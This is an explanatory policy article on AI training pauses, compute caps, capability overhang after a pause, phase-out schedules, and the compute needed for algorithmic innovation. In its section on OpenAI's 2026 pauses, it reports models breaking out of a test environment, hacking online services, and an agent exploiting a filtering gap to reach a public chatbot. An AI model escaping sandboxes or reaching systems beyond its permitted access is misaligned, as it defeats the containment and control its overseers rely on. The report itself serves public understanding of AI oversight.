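# Algorithmic research during an AI training pause, and the overhang it could create

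## What would a training pause stop, and what would it leave running?

An AI training pause is a temporary stop to the training of AI systems, usually only those above a set size. Supporters want to give researchers time to learn how to control powerful systems and governments time to write rules for them. Most proposals target training because the largest training runs need huge numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors can find and count. Research into better training methods needs far fewer chips, and some of it needs none, so it would probably continue. Critics of a pause argue that the results would pile up unused and that AI capabilities would jump when the pause ended. Whether they are right depends first on what a pause would stop.

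### Training runs and compute caps

A training run produces an AI model. The developer starts with a network of adjustable numbers, often many billions of them, runs data through it, and adjusts the numbers after each batch to improve the outputs. Engineers call the computing power this takes "compute" and count the total in FLOP, short for floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. Larger runs have generally produced more capable models, so developers have scaled them up. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute behind the top models grew 1.5 billion times in fourteen years.

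Computing on that scale is hard to hide. Regulatory proposals often use a threshold of 10^20 operations per second for a cluster of linked chips. A recent AI chip performs roughly 10^15 operations per second, so a cluster at the threshold has about 100,000 chips. Each chip uses a kilowatt or more, including cooling, so the cluster draws over 100 megawatts, about as much as a small city, and needs a building and a grid connection large enough to support it.

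The big cluster would reach 10^25 FLOP, the usual threshold for a single run, in 28 hours at full speed. A cluster of 1,000 chips, which needs only a modest hall, would take nearly four months at full speed and longer in practice. Inspectors could hardly miss the very largest runs, but a developer willing to wait months could reach the threshold in a fairly ordinary data centre, where the run would be harder to notice.

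A compute cap is a legal limit on the FLOP that a developer may use in one training run, or on the chips that one actor may use. Al Ramiah and colleagues, one of whom belongs to the campaign group PauseAI, describe how governments could enforce one. A registry would track each advanced chip from the factory to its owner, and sellers would have to verify their customers' identities, much as banks do. Manufacturers could build a FLOP limit into the chips, or restrict how many can connect in one cluster. Auditors would inspect data centres' usage logs, and regulators would fine violators or seize their chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that some of these measures are not ready, the modified hardware least of all.

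A fixed ceiling also becomes less effective over time, because better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have an expert panel regularly revise the ceiling using capability tests, changing it when a new model matches the previous best with less compute. The European Commission can similarly update the compute thresholds in the European Union's AI Act without a vote of the full Parliament, but those thresholds trigger extra scrutiny and do not forbid anything.

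### What pause proposals leave alone

The best-known call for a pause is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published in March 2023. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Thousands of people signed, many of them AI scientists. The letter stated that it was not asking for a halt to AI development in general.

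A six-month pause might have stopped very little. *Pause For Thought*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten about a 2023 debate among people worried about AI risk, reports that nobody in the debate would defend a simple six-month pause, although many of them had signed the letter calling for one. One reason was that most people expected the companies to need more than six months of preliminary work before their next big run anyway, so a ban on big runs during that time would barely have delayed them.

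The debaters roughly agreed on what a serious pause would contain. Governments would ban models trained with more compute than a set limit, such as the amount used to train GPT-4. They would enforce the ban by monitoring high-performance chips and refusing to export them to countries that didn't join the pause. New uses of existing models would remain legal, as would smaller models, perhaps under a regulator modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration.

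The pause would still allow a lot of work. Theorists can keep studying why training succeeds and how to make it cheaper. Engineers can try new methods in experiments below the cap. Companies can keep selling access to their existing models and using them in their own work, including as research assistants. Chip designers can finish the next generation of chips, and factories can keep making the current one.

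Drafters also have to decide what counts as one training run. Developers improve a finished model through further rounds of training, mainly reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. If the law counts each round separately, a developer can keep improving its largest existing model through rounds that are each legal. Nora Belrose, who argued against a pause in the 2023 debate, predicted similar loopholes, such as models that have fewer parameters (adjustable numbers) than GPT-4 but use them more efficiently.

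"Pausing AI" can mean measures of quite different scope. The usual proposal is a cap on large training runs. A halt to all training would also forbid small runs, and therefore most experiments, since testing a new training method normally means training a model with it. A halt to research would go further and forbid any search for better methods, even with pencil and paper. Proposals to restrict research raise their own enforcement problems.

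| Activity | Cap on large runs | Halt to all training | Halt to training and research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training runs | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| Training experiments below the cap | Continue | Stop | Stop |
| Theory | Continues | Continues | Stops |
| Existing models in products | Continue | Continue | Continue |
| Existing models as AI research assistants | Continue | Continue | Stop |
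| Chip design and production | Continue | Continue | Continue |

Even the widest of these measures does not restrict the chip industry. That requires a separate hardware pause, which is a halt to making, improving or installing AI chips.

Proposals also differ on timing. *Pause For Thought* distinguishes the simple pause of fixed length from a "surgical" pause, which would begin just before AI becomes dangerous and last about as long as the leading developers' head start over their rivals. A "regulatory" pause would last until governments had set up an agency able to vet new models. A "total stop" would have no planned end, but *Pause For Thought* argues that it could delay dangerous AI by a few decades at best, because algorithms and chips would keep improving until someone could train a dangerous system on a laptop. Length matters for the argument about a jump because a longer pause gives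 everything that the table lists as continuing more time to accumulate.

### Effective compute and overhang

A simple identity shows where the accumulation happens:

**effective compute = money spent × price-performance × software efficiency**

The physical compute of a training run is the money spent on it multiplied by price-performance, the number of FLOP that a dollar of hardware buys. Software efficiency is the factor by which better algorithms and data have reduced the compute needed for a given result since some starting date. If new methods reach the old result with a third of the compute, software efficiency has risen from 1 to 3, and a run of 10^25 FLOP can do what used to take 3 × 10^25.

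A cap written in FLOP limits the compute used in a single training run, which is the money spent on the run multiplied by the FLOP each dollar buys. Suppose a dollar buys 5 × 10^17 FLOP. A run at a cap of 10^25 FLOP then costs $20 million. If price-performance doubles during the pause, the same run costs $10 million, and the developer can do two for the old price or spend the difference on experiments. The cap does not limit the developer's total budget, the price-performance of chips, or software efficiency. It may slow software progress indirectly, because researchers could not test ideas on large runs. *Pause For Thought* guesses that this effect would be very slight and that hardware progress would not slow at all, but both guesses need evidence.

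Overhang is the gap between the capabilities developers have and those they could quickly reach if a restriction were lifted. The hardware part comes from the first two factors. If chips deliver twice as much computation per dollar at the end of the pause, and developers have three times as much to spend, the first large training run after the pause can use six times as many FLOP as the last one before it. Chips installed during the pause add to the overhang even if companies bought them for other purposes, because a company that expanded its fleet to serve customers can switch much of it to training as soon as the cap is lifted.

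The software part of the overhang depends on where the cap is set. Imagine that the largest existing models took 10^27 FLOP to train and that the law limits new runs to 10^25. During the pause, researchers make training ten times more efficient. The best legal run can then match a 10^26 FLOP run using the old methods. That still falls short of models already in service, so the frontier has not moved. But if the cap were lifted, a developer could repeat the 10^27 run with the new methods and get the equivalent of 10^28, so the whole tenfold gain is overhang.

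The software part of the overhang has a limit. If the cap is a hundredth of the compute used in the largest run before the pause, legal runs overtake the old models once software efficiency has risen more than a hundredfold, and any further gain reaches users during the pause as progress under the cap. More generally, let *C* be the compute of the largest run before the pause, *K* the cap and *S* the gain in software efficiency since the pause began. The software part of the overhang, as a multiple of effective compute, is the smaller of *S* and *C/K*.

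A cap at the existing frontier, roughly what the 2023 letter asked for, makes *C/K* equal to 1 and creates no software overhang, because developers can use each improvement in a legal run as soon as they find it. A cap far below the frontier holds back more capability while it lasts but leaves a larger overhang when it ends. A halt to all training is the extreme case, because developers could not use any new training method until it ended.

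The formula assumes that a new method helps small and large runs by the same factor. But some methods, called scale-dependent improvements, usually help more as runs get larger. Even if a pause caps runs at frontier size, developers can't get part of the gain from these methods until larger runs are allowed, and researchers confined to small runs may not notice that they have found anything valuable.

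### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI twice stopped part of its training in 2026. In July, its models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped the jobs in its research clusters that let its most advanced models execute code or use tools with internet access, and restored these jobs one at a time. On 7 August, it determined that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the level of hacking ability that OpenAI's safety rules class as critical.

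According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. On 18 August, the date of that account, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many jobs involving Astra, with safety and alignment work due to resume first. Smaller-scale training and evaluations continued, partly to test the new safeguards. Other research and work on customer products also continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

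OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figures for either. The August account omits the dates of the two weeks, the size of the runs that stopped, and what OpenAI did with the idle chips. The month is also a little unclear. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company first disclosed a pause in some work in early August, while *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the first halt to July.

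The second pause followed an incident on 20 September. An AI agent in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filtering of the system that looks up internet addresses and got through to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to a statement quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Inference means running a finished or half-finished model, as opposed to changing it. The Beijing business daily 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that ChatGPT and the public programming interface kept working. OpenAI said it would keep the pause in place until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested the system further. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November,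 describes the safeguard for the research stage as containing models in sandboxed environments, sealed off from outside systems. Condon reports that the company expects to pause again as other problems emerge.

Both pauses differed from a compute cap. OpenAI chose what to stop based on how capable a model was and what it could access, and stated no limit in FLOP. The September pause was broader than a cap on training in one respect, because it also covered the use of existing top models with tools. A training cap would still allow that use, which matters a great deal if those models do research. The announced pause did not cover work on less capable models.

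The two pauses also provide little evidence about whether capabilities jump afterwards. The first stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models for only two weeks, which is too short for chips or algorithms to improve much. Competitors were free to keep training during both pauses. Without figures for the training that OpenAI postponed, outsiders cannot tell whether gains in its next release reflect progress that built up during a pause or its ordinary pace of improvement.

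## Why might capabilities jump when a pause ends, and would lifting it gradually help?

Critics predict a jump after limits lasting months or years, and OpenAI's two pauses were too short to test that prediction. Nobody has run a pause that long, so their argument rests on arithmetic and on guesses about how developers and governments would behave.

### The argument for a jump

Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought* summarizes the argument that when a six-month pause ended, every company would rush to build systems on the better hardware available by then, and six months of progress would arrive in "one giant jump".

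*Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, by the campaign group PauseAI, quotes and responds to Nora Belrose's estimate of how much hardware could improve during a pause. The price-performance of graphics chips, which most AI runs on, doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, it would rise 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty. Belrose expected any realistic pause to let hardware development continue, because the same chips are used in consumer electronics and scientific computing. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, developers could immediately train much more powerful models for the same money.

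These figures are a strong argument against a ten-year pause but a weak one against a six-month pause. Doubling every 2.5 years is about 1.3× a year, or 14% in six months, which a company with an unchanged budget would hardly notice. Alexander's version would produce a giant jump only if companies also expanded their budgets and chip fleets during the pause, or if new training methods accumulated unused.

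Researchers would probably keep finding new methods during a pause. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Increased investment could then make the jump in capabilities larger. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the Substack writer felipecalerof points out that cheaper chips and better methods raise the expected return on a large training run, so investors would put more into the first runs after a pause than they put into the last ones before it.

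According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, all this produces a jump only if the limit ends suddenly and developers can catch up with where they would have been without it. If progress merely resumed at its old rate, there would be no jump, and a three-year pause would leave AI three years behind for good. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* describes the feared outcome as very rapid growth until capabilities return to their previous trend, but finds no other technology in which this has happened. The arithmetic later in this section assumes full catch-up, which favours the critics.

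### Why the speed would matter

Belrose worries about a jump because alignment research, which tries to get AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend, relies largely on trial and error. Researchers study a system, find out where it misbehaves, and correct it. If each new system is only modestly more powerful than the last, they have time to do this before the next one arrives, and they can use the well-tested previous generation to help. In a "fast takeoff", where capabilities rise very quickly, they have much less time at each level, and a system may become too powerful to correct before anyone understands its faults.

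Belrose attributed almost all of the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI to fast takeoffs, and thought them unlikely by default because each increase in training compute brings a smaller improvement. On that view, a pause could create a danger that ordinary progress would have avoided. A jump in capabilities would also give regulators less time to prepare. AI Impacts expects smoother progress to help governments, standard-setters and auditors get ready for powerful systems.

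The timing of the jump also matters. felipecalerof describes a "critical window", a range of capabilities just below dangerous levels, in which safety work is most productive because researchers can experiment on systems similar to the dangerous ones. A pause that begins and ends well before the window may do no harm, since the rapid growth afterwards could be over by the time developers reach it. But if developers pass through the window during the rapid growth, the pause will have given safety researchers more time with weak systems and less time with strong ones.

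How much worse a jump makes things depends on how dangerous AI would have been anyway. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, the research organisation Forethought's critique of a proposed agreement between the United States and China, makes this point about the most extreme kind of jump, an intelligence explosion. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, so progress accelerates. If an explosion is coming anyway and is 99% likely to cause human extinction, making it a hundred times faster adds almost nothing to the risk. But if there would otherwise have been no explosion, and the risk was 10%, stored-up compute could make the outlook much worse. Pessimists about alignment can therefore accept most of the argument for a jump and still want a pause.

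### Barnett's dilemma

Matthew Barnett, another participant in the 2023 debate, argued that the longer a pause lasted, the larger the jump at the end would be, so a government that saw the jump coming would hesitate to lift the pause and might extend it repeatedly. Alexander summarizes the dilemma in *Pause For Thought*, writing that an indefinite pause would either collapse, releasing the overhang, or need increasingly harsh international pressure to continue.

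Barnett had precedents for thinking a pause could be extended. Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power was supposed to last three months but became part of a permanent phase-out. The 1958 moratorium on atmospheric nuclear tests turned into a treaty five years later. Other moratoriums ended quickly, including the voluntary one on recombinant DNA research in 1974, so Barnett gave a wide estimate of a 10% to 50% chance that society would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end date.

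Such a pause would get harder to maintain each year. Barnett estimated that the price of computation has halved every two or three years since 1945. Even if an international ban raised the cost of hardware by 1,000%, about a decade of further progress would cancel the increase. Better algorithms would make a dangerous system cheaper still. Enforcers would eventually have to monitor fairly ordinary computers and the people who work on them, and Barnett doubted that anything short of a global police state could do that for more than a few decades.

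The dilemma unfolds much faster in a formal model by the economist Gan (2026). *Agreements Have a Clock* considers two rival countries, one six months behind the other, that agree to stop advancing their AI. Both keep installing chips, so their compute doubles every six months. The lagging country would need 12 months to reach the other's frozen frontier if it cheated on the first day, but less than six months if it cheated after two years, because it would have more chips. Its rival would then have less time to notice and respond, so both countries would have to spend more on monitoring, until monitoring cost more than the pause was worth to them.

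In Gan's invented scenario, the agreement stops being worth keeping after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, and if the cost doubles, the agreement never starts. These dates are illustrations, not forecasts. The two halves of Barnett's dilemma are connected in the model, because the growing stock of chips that would make the jump larger also makes the pause harder to keep.

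PauseAI would set no end date. It wants development to resume only when there is broad consensus that developers know how to build frontier AI safely, including models trained on more advanced hardware. If that condition were met, a jump in capabilities would do little harm. But researchers would have to show that it was met by studying models below the cap, and a method that works on those might fail on a model with many times their effective compute. The pause would also last as long as the research took, so it could become the indefinite pause that Barnett described.

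David Manheim, who argued for strict regulation in the same debate, accepted part of this. Manheim was mostly convinced that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade, but did not believe a policy would stay in place indefinitely once people agreed it no longer served a purpose.

### A three-year pause in numbers

To separate the gains that would accumulate from those that would not, suppose a pause lasts three years, software progress makes training 3× more efficient each year, hardware price-performance improves 1.3× a year, and developers' spending on their largest runs stays constant. Researchers disagree about the rate of software progress, but 3× is good enough for an example, and 1.3× is close to Belrose's figure.

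If governments stop all training for three years, nobody can use the improvements in software and hardware to train models until the pause ends. By then, software efficiency has risen 3 × 3 × 3 = 27-fold and price-performance about 2.2-fold, so the first large run after the pause has about 59 times the effective compute of the last one before it. Developers would have reached the same level without a pause through steady growth of 3.9× a year, but now they make three years' worth of progress in the time it takes to train the new model.

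Now suppose the law forbids only runs larger than the biggest one before the pause. This cap creates no software overhang, so the 27-fold software gain reaches users gradually while the cap is in place. Only the 2.2-fold hardware gain remains when the cap is lifted, which is about seven months of progress at the ordinary pace of 3.9× a year.

Assuming constant spending favors the case for a pause, because developers have been increasing their spending. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, cites an estimate that the compute used to train machine-learning models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, which is 4× a year. Suppose potential training compute, the largest run developers could carry out if it were legal, keeps growing 4.1× a year during the pause. The remainder at the end is then about 69-fold. Ordinary progress is also faster in this version,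 at 12.3× a year, so a 69-fold jump equals about 20 months of it.

A cap well below the frontier falls between these cases. If the law allows training runs up to a tenth the size of the largest one before the pause, the first tenfold software gain only lets legal models match the old ones. The remaining 2.7-fold gain gives users better models than they had before the pause.

| What the law forbids for three years | Gain from training during the pause | Jump at the end, constant spending | Jump at the end, potential training compute growing 4.1× a year |
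|---|---|---|---|
| All training | None | 59-fold | About 1,860-fold |
| Runs above a tenth of the old maximum | 2.7-fold | 22-fold | About 690-fold |
| Runs above the old maximum | 27-fold | 2.2-fold | 69-fold |

In either version, multiplying the gain during the pause by the jump at the end gives the same total in every row, apart from rounding. If developers can catch up fully, the overhang equals the progress the pause held back. Software gains that developers can use below the cap make the pause less effective, but they do not add to the jump. Anyone who argues that continued algorithmic research would both make a cap useless and cause a huge jump when the cap ended is counting the same gains twice.

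If spending stays constant, a cap at the old maximum still allows about four-fifths of ordinary progress, so lifting it would cause little jump. If potential training compute grows 4.1× a year, the cap holds back a bit more than half of ordinary progress. But that growth would require spending to more than triple every year, and developers might struggle to raise the money if they could not use it to train larger models. AI Impacts notes that better AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for further progress, so a pause might shrink the budgets that a large jump would need. The 69-fold figure is therefore nearer to a worst case than to a central estimate for a cap at this level.

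Scale-dependent improvements are the exception, because part of their gain accumulates even under a cap at the frontier. If the methods found during the pause cut costs 27-fold in the larger runs that become legal afterwards, but only 9-fold in runs at the cap, a threefold software gain remains when the pause ends. Combined with the hardware gain in the constant-spending case, this makes the jump 6.6-fold instead of 2.2-fold.

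A pause law can also be written so that software gains accumulate unused. PauseAI would forbid any model that is trained with more than 10^25 FLOP or that its developer expects to be more capable than GPT-4. The second condition stops developers from using better methods to surpass GPT-4, even in runs below the compute cap. An expert panel that lowered the cap each time training became more efficient would have the same effect. Rules like these keep capabilities from rising under the cap, and in the example they increase the jump to the full 59-fold.

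### Raising the limit in steps

If the danger lies in lifting the limit all at once, governments could raise it in steps. AI Impacts recommends that anyone designing a ceiling on training compute plan for what follows it, and suggests a gradually increasing ceiling or a system of safety audits instead of a ceiling that expires. Belrose accepted that an ideal pause would be phased out over a fairly long period, but argued that this could not fully solve the problem, because the hardware that developers could legally use would still improve faster during the phase-out than it would have without a pause.

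We can check Belrose's claim with the same example. After three years of a cap at the old maximum, with potential training compute growing 4.1× a year, developers could carry out runs 69 times larger than the law allows. Because their potential keeps growing while the cap rises, closing the gap in another three years requires raising the cap about 4,750-fold, or 17× a year, compared with the normal 4.1×. In general, closing the gap in *T* years after a pause of *P* years requires multiplying the cap each year by 4.1 raised to the power 1 + *P*/*T*, so a slower schedule needs a smaller annual rise.

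Software keeps improving 3× a year throughout, so effective compute speeds up less than the cap does. The last column below shows how many months of ordinary progress developers make in each year of the phase-out, where ordinary progress means effective compute growing 12.3× a year.

| Time taken to close the gap | Annual rise in the cap | Ordinary progress made each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 283× | 32 months |
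| 3 years | 17× | 19 months |
| 6 years | 8.3× | 15 months |
| 10 years | 6.3× | 14 months |
| Never | 4.1× | 12 months |

Belrose is right that legal compute must grow faster than normal under any schedule that closes the gap, but governments can choose how much faster. A one-year phase-out is not much better than a sudden end, whereas a ten-year phase-out speeds up progress by only about a sixth, which alignment researchers would find much easier to manage. If developers' spending had stayed constant, even a three-year phase-out would bring only about 14 months of progress a year.

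Raising the cap at the normal rate of 4.1× a year avoids any acceleration. Training runs then stay three years behind where they would have been for as long as potential compute grows at the same rate, while software keeps improving as before. But spending can't triple every year forever. If it levelled off when the pause ended, potential compute would grow only as fast as price-performance, 1.3× a year, and the cap would catch up in less than four years. felipecalerof similarly suggests raising training caps slowly until they reach a size beyond which larger runs are physically impractical. The cap would then no longer restrict anyone, so removing it would cause no jump.

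Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* shows how developers could use the unused chips for safety research in the meantime. In Gan's model, a company normally spends half its compute on making its AI more capable. If it waits a year while its compute quadruples, it can then follow the same path at the same speed using only an eighth of its compute, and put the rest into safety research. With compute doubling every six months, a three-year wait would cut the share to less than 1%. This depends on someone being able to stop the company from using the extra compute for faster progress.

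A slow phase-out is harder to carry out than to schedule, because it leaves a large overhang in place for years. As felipecalerof explains, the overhang makes it cheaper to reach the forbidden capabilities, so more companies and countries can afford to, and it increases how much anyone would gain by cheating. A slowly rising cap leaves a smaller overhang than a complete pause would, but improvements in chips and algorithms keep adding to it.

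Governments may also abandon the schedule. AI Impacts lists several ways a ceiling could end suddenly: a law expires without renewal, a court strikes it down, or news of a rival's progress frightens the government into repealing it. Belrose expected the end of a pause to become a political fight largely unconnected to the state of safety research. Countries outside the agreement would be catching up, which would put pressure on those inside to lift the pause as fast as possible.

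A limit that rises automatically could avoid a fight over the timetable. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests, among other options, that companies should use a model in their own AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. The limit then rises as newer models reach that age. The rule slows the loop in which better AI speeds up AI research, and it doesn't need an end date or regular votes to loosen it. Repealing it would still give companies up to nine months' worth of better research assistants at once.

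AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, has also produced the most detailed proposal for a slow international schedule. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes the proposal, in which the United States and China would agree on a "moving capabilities ceiling" and raise it together in the early 2030s. They would stop raising it in the mid-2030s, when AI reached the level of the best human experts, and use those systems to work on alignment. If that work succeeded, they would raise the ceiling again in about 2040.

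Plan A's timetable is meant to avoid both halves of Barnett's dilemma. Its designers want the pause to end within a decade or two because they expect a longer one to fail. Arms control treaties tend to break down eventually, and enforcement would get harder as chips and algorithms improved. They also assume that each country might hide about 1.5% of its chips, and they calculate that it would take more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with those chips.

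Plan A's ceiling applies to capabilities, so unused algorithms would accumulate as well as chips. Companies could research new algorithms but would have to publish them, and an international body would decide which were too dangerous to use. Forethought points out that anyone who broke the agreement could use all the forbidden methods almost immediately. Total compute would also rise about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. AI Futures Project estimates that ten times more compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. On that basis, Forethought calculates that an explosion would run 25 times faster if the agreement collapsed in 2033. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion would run about 600 times faster, so one that would have taken a year could take a day. The 2040 figure is very uncertain because it applies one rough ratio four times, but even a small fraction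 of that speed-up would leave little time to react.

AI Futures Project concedes that unused compute "could lead to a very fast takeoff once the agreement dissolves". To prevent this, it proposes putting each country's data centres within the other's reach, so that either country can destroy the other's if it cheats. Forethought doubts that a government would carry out the threat. Destroying the data centres alone would not be enough, because the cheat could quickly build new ones. The other side would also have to destroy chip factories and automated industry, and its own economy would suffer enormously when the cheat retaliated. If neither government believes the threat, the ceiling lasts only while both still want it, and a collapse late in the schedule would release far more than one near the start.

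## How much algorithmic research can be done with little compute?

The three-year example above assumes that software keeps improving threefold a year during a pause, even though researchers could no longer test ideas in the largest runs. Whether software would keep improving that fast depends on how much compute the research needs, which may be far below any likely cap.

### Thirty-six innovations and their cost

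Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (not the Matthew Barnett of the dilemma above) tried to measure this in a July 2025 paper, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. The paper lists 36 innovations in pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. All 36 were used in Meta's Llama 3 or in DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Both developers had described their training in detail. For each innovation, Barnett found the paper behind it, added up the FLOP used to train all the researchers' models, and recorded the combined speed of their chips where the paper gave it.

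| Innovation | Purpose | FLOP for all experiments | Hardware, in H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | Lets a model relate all the words in a passage to each other at once | 4 × 10^19 | 0.08 |
| ZeRO (2019) | Splits the data needed for training across many chips | Negligible | 50 |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Speeds up the Transformer's main calculation by moving less data in and out of memory | 6 × 10^20 | 2.5 |
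| Chinchilla scaling laws (2022) | Give the best balance between model size and amount of data | 1 × 10^23 | Not known |
| Multi-head latent attention (2024) | Shrinks the memory a model needs for long texts | 1.6 × 10^23 | Not known |
| Multi-token prediction (2024) | Trains a model to predict several pieces of text at a time | 3.9 × 10^23 | Not known |

The Transformer is the design behind most current language models, and its inventors trained all their models on one machine with eight chips. Together those chips were about a twelfth as fast as a single H100, the Nvidia chip that many developers used in 2023 and 2024.

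Nine of the 36 innovations needed negligible FLOP. Most of these are faster ways to compute mathematically the same result, so researchers can check that they work without training a whole model. They can still need a lot of hardware for a short time. ZeRO used the equivalent of 50 H100s, and one method of dividing training across a cluster used nearly 500.

Barnett found that about half of the innovations would still have been possible if each project could use only as much compute as OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. A limit of eight H100s would have allowed about the same share. Both caps are very strict. The usual cap of 10^25 FLOP per run would not have blocked anything on the list. Even multi-token prediction, the entry that used the most compute, took less than 4% of that amount for all its experiments together.

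The strict caps would block a much larger share of recent work than the overall figure of "about half". By Barnett's figures, a budget of 10^22 FLOP per project would have allowed 24 of the 36 innovations, but only one of the eight from 2024. The hardware result is even less informative about recent work, because 13 innovations, including all eight from 2024, have no hardware estimate.

Among innovations that needed more than negligible FLOP, the FLOP needed rose about 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), and the speed of the hardware rose about 2.1-fold a year. Both grew faster than price-performance, so better price-performance doesn't fully explain the growth. If the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, and Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow algorithmic progress. A cap of 10^25 FLOP would be ten times the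 projected 2028 median, and the median project would not use that much until about 2030. Even then, it could spread the total over many smaller runs.

### What the count leaves out

Barnett counted only the experiments in published papers about successful ideas. This count leaves out failed experiments, the earlier research that each idea built on, and later work to check that the idea still helped in larger models. These omissions make the research seem to have needed less compute than it did, so the study overstates how much of it could have gone ahead under a cap.

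The failed attempts alone could take a lot of compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Only 9.6% of that paid for the final training runs of models it released. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. At a few times 10^17 FLOP per dollar, OpenAI's remaining $4.5 billion would buy over 10^27 FLOP, thousands of times the compute used for the most compute-intensive innovation in Barnett's list. That total covers many projects, and OpenAI might have managed with less, so it doesn't show how much compute one discovery takes. But it is large enough that discoveries could take much more compute than the published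 papers report.

The study also leaves out innovations that closed laboratories such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic haven't published. These companies work at the largest scales, so their methods may have taken more compute to develop. If so, the study again overstates what a cap would allow, but outsiders can't check this.

Barnett probably underestimated the share of innovations that could be developed under a compute cap, because the analysis excluded post-training, the later stages in which developers refine a model's behavior and reasoning. Post-training used much less compute than pre-training at the time, so more of its innovations would probably have fitted under a cap. This is less certain now that developers use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning.

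The researchers in the study also had no cap on compute and little reason to save it. With a fixed budget, they could have run smaller experiments or abandoned weak ideas sooner, and if they had fewer chips, they could have used them for longer. The study therefore understates what they could have achieved under a cap, but perhaps not by much, because the amount of compute needed varies so widely between innovations. Doubling a budget of 10^22 FLOP would have allowed only one more innovation.

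Barnett's count gives every innovation equal weight, so the Transformer counts as much as a minor change to how a model splits up text. If the most valuable innovations took little compute to develop, a strict compute cap would slow progress less than the count implies, and if they took a lot, it would slow progress more.

These omissions do little to weaken the conclusion about a cap at 10^25 FLOP. Even if multi-token prediction actually took 25 times the published compute, its researchers could have stayed within the cap by splitting the work into separate runs. For a cap near GPT-2's level, the omissions matter much more, and "about half" is probably too high for research today. Similarly, Barnett writes in *The Closing Window* (2026) that governments would probably need some restrictions on research itself to hold AI back for more than a few months.

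### Do small experiments find the methods that matter?

A method that takes little compute to invent may still need large runs to show its value. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) divides algorithmic advances into two kinds. "Compute-independent" advances help about equally at every scale. "Compute-dependent" advances are the scale-dependent improvements described earlier, and can even do some harm in small models.

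They tested the distinction by training small versions of GPT-2, with 50 million and 110 million parameters, and adding one method at a time. They measured each method's compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much compute the unmodified model needed to predict text equally well. A gain below 1 means the method made training less efficient.

| Method | Expected type | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
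|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization (keeps signals inside the network at a steady size) | Independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary position embeddings (encode the order of words) | Independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| All three together | Independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention (shares some calculations to save memory) | Dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
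| Sparse attention (relates each word to only some of the others) | Dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |

FlashAttention hardly changes the number of FLOP needed but lets chips perform them faster. It cut the larger model's training time from 484 to 320 minutes.

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that models would keep improving even if the world's computing power were frozen. Their small models improved a good deal, and the two methods they expected to depend on scale became less harmful as the model grew. But the combined gain from the three "independent" methods fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. If gains kept shrinking like this, methods found under a low compute cap would help during the pause but would help much less in the large runs after it.

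The experiments are too small to settle this. The two models differ only about twofold in size, and each run stopped after 50,000 of the roughly 600,000 steps in full training. The last two rows also conflict with the paper's own definition of gain. Both methods ended with a lower error than the unmodified version in the larger model, so their gains should be at least 1. The direction of the change is probably right, but the exact figures are doubtful.

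The paper also estimates gains from earlier publications. It puts the Transformer at 20–50×, mixture of experts, which uses only part of a very large network for each piece of text, at 7–11×, and layer normalization and rotary embeddings at about 1.7× each. The largest gains thus come from methods that depend on scale, so Sanderson and colleagues think that restricting hardware would slow progress without stopping it. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) followed up with their own experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. At small scales, they could trace less than a tenfold gain to the innovations they tested.

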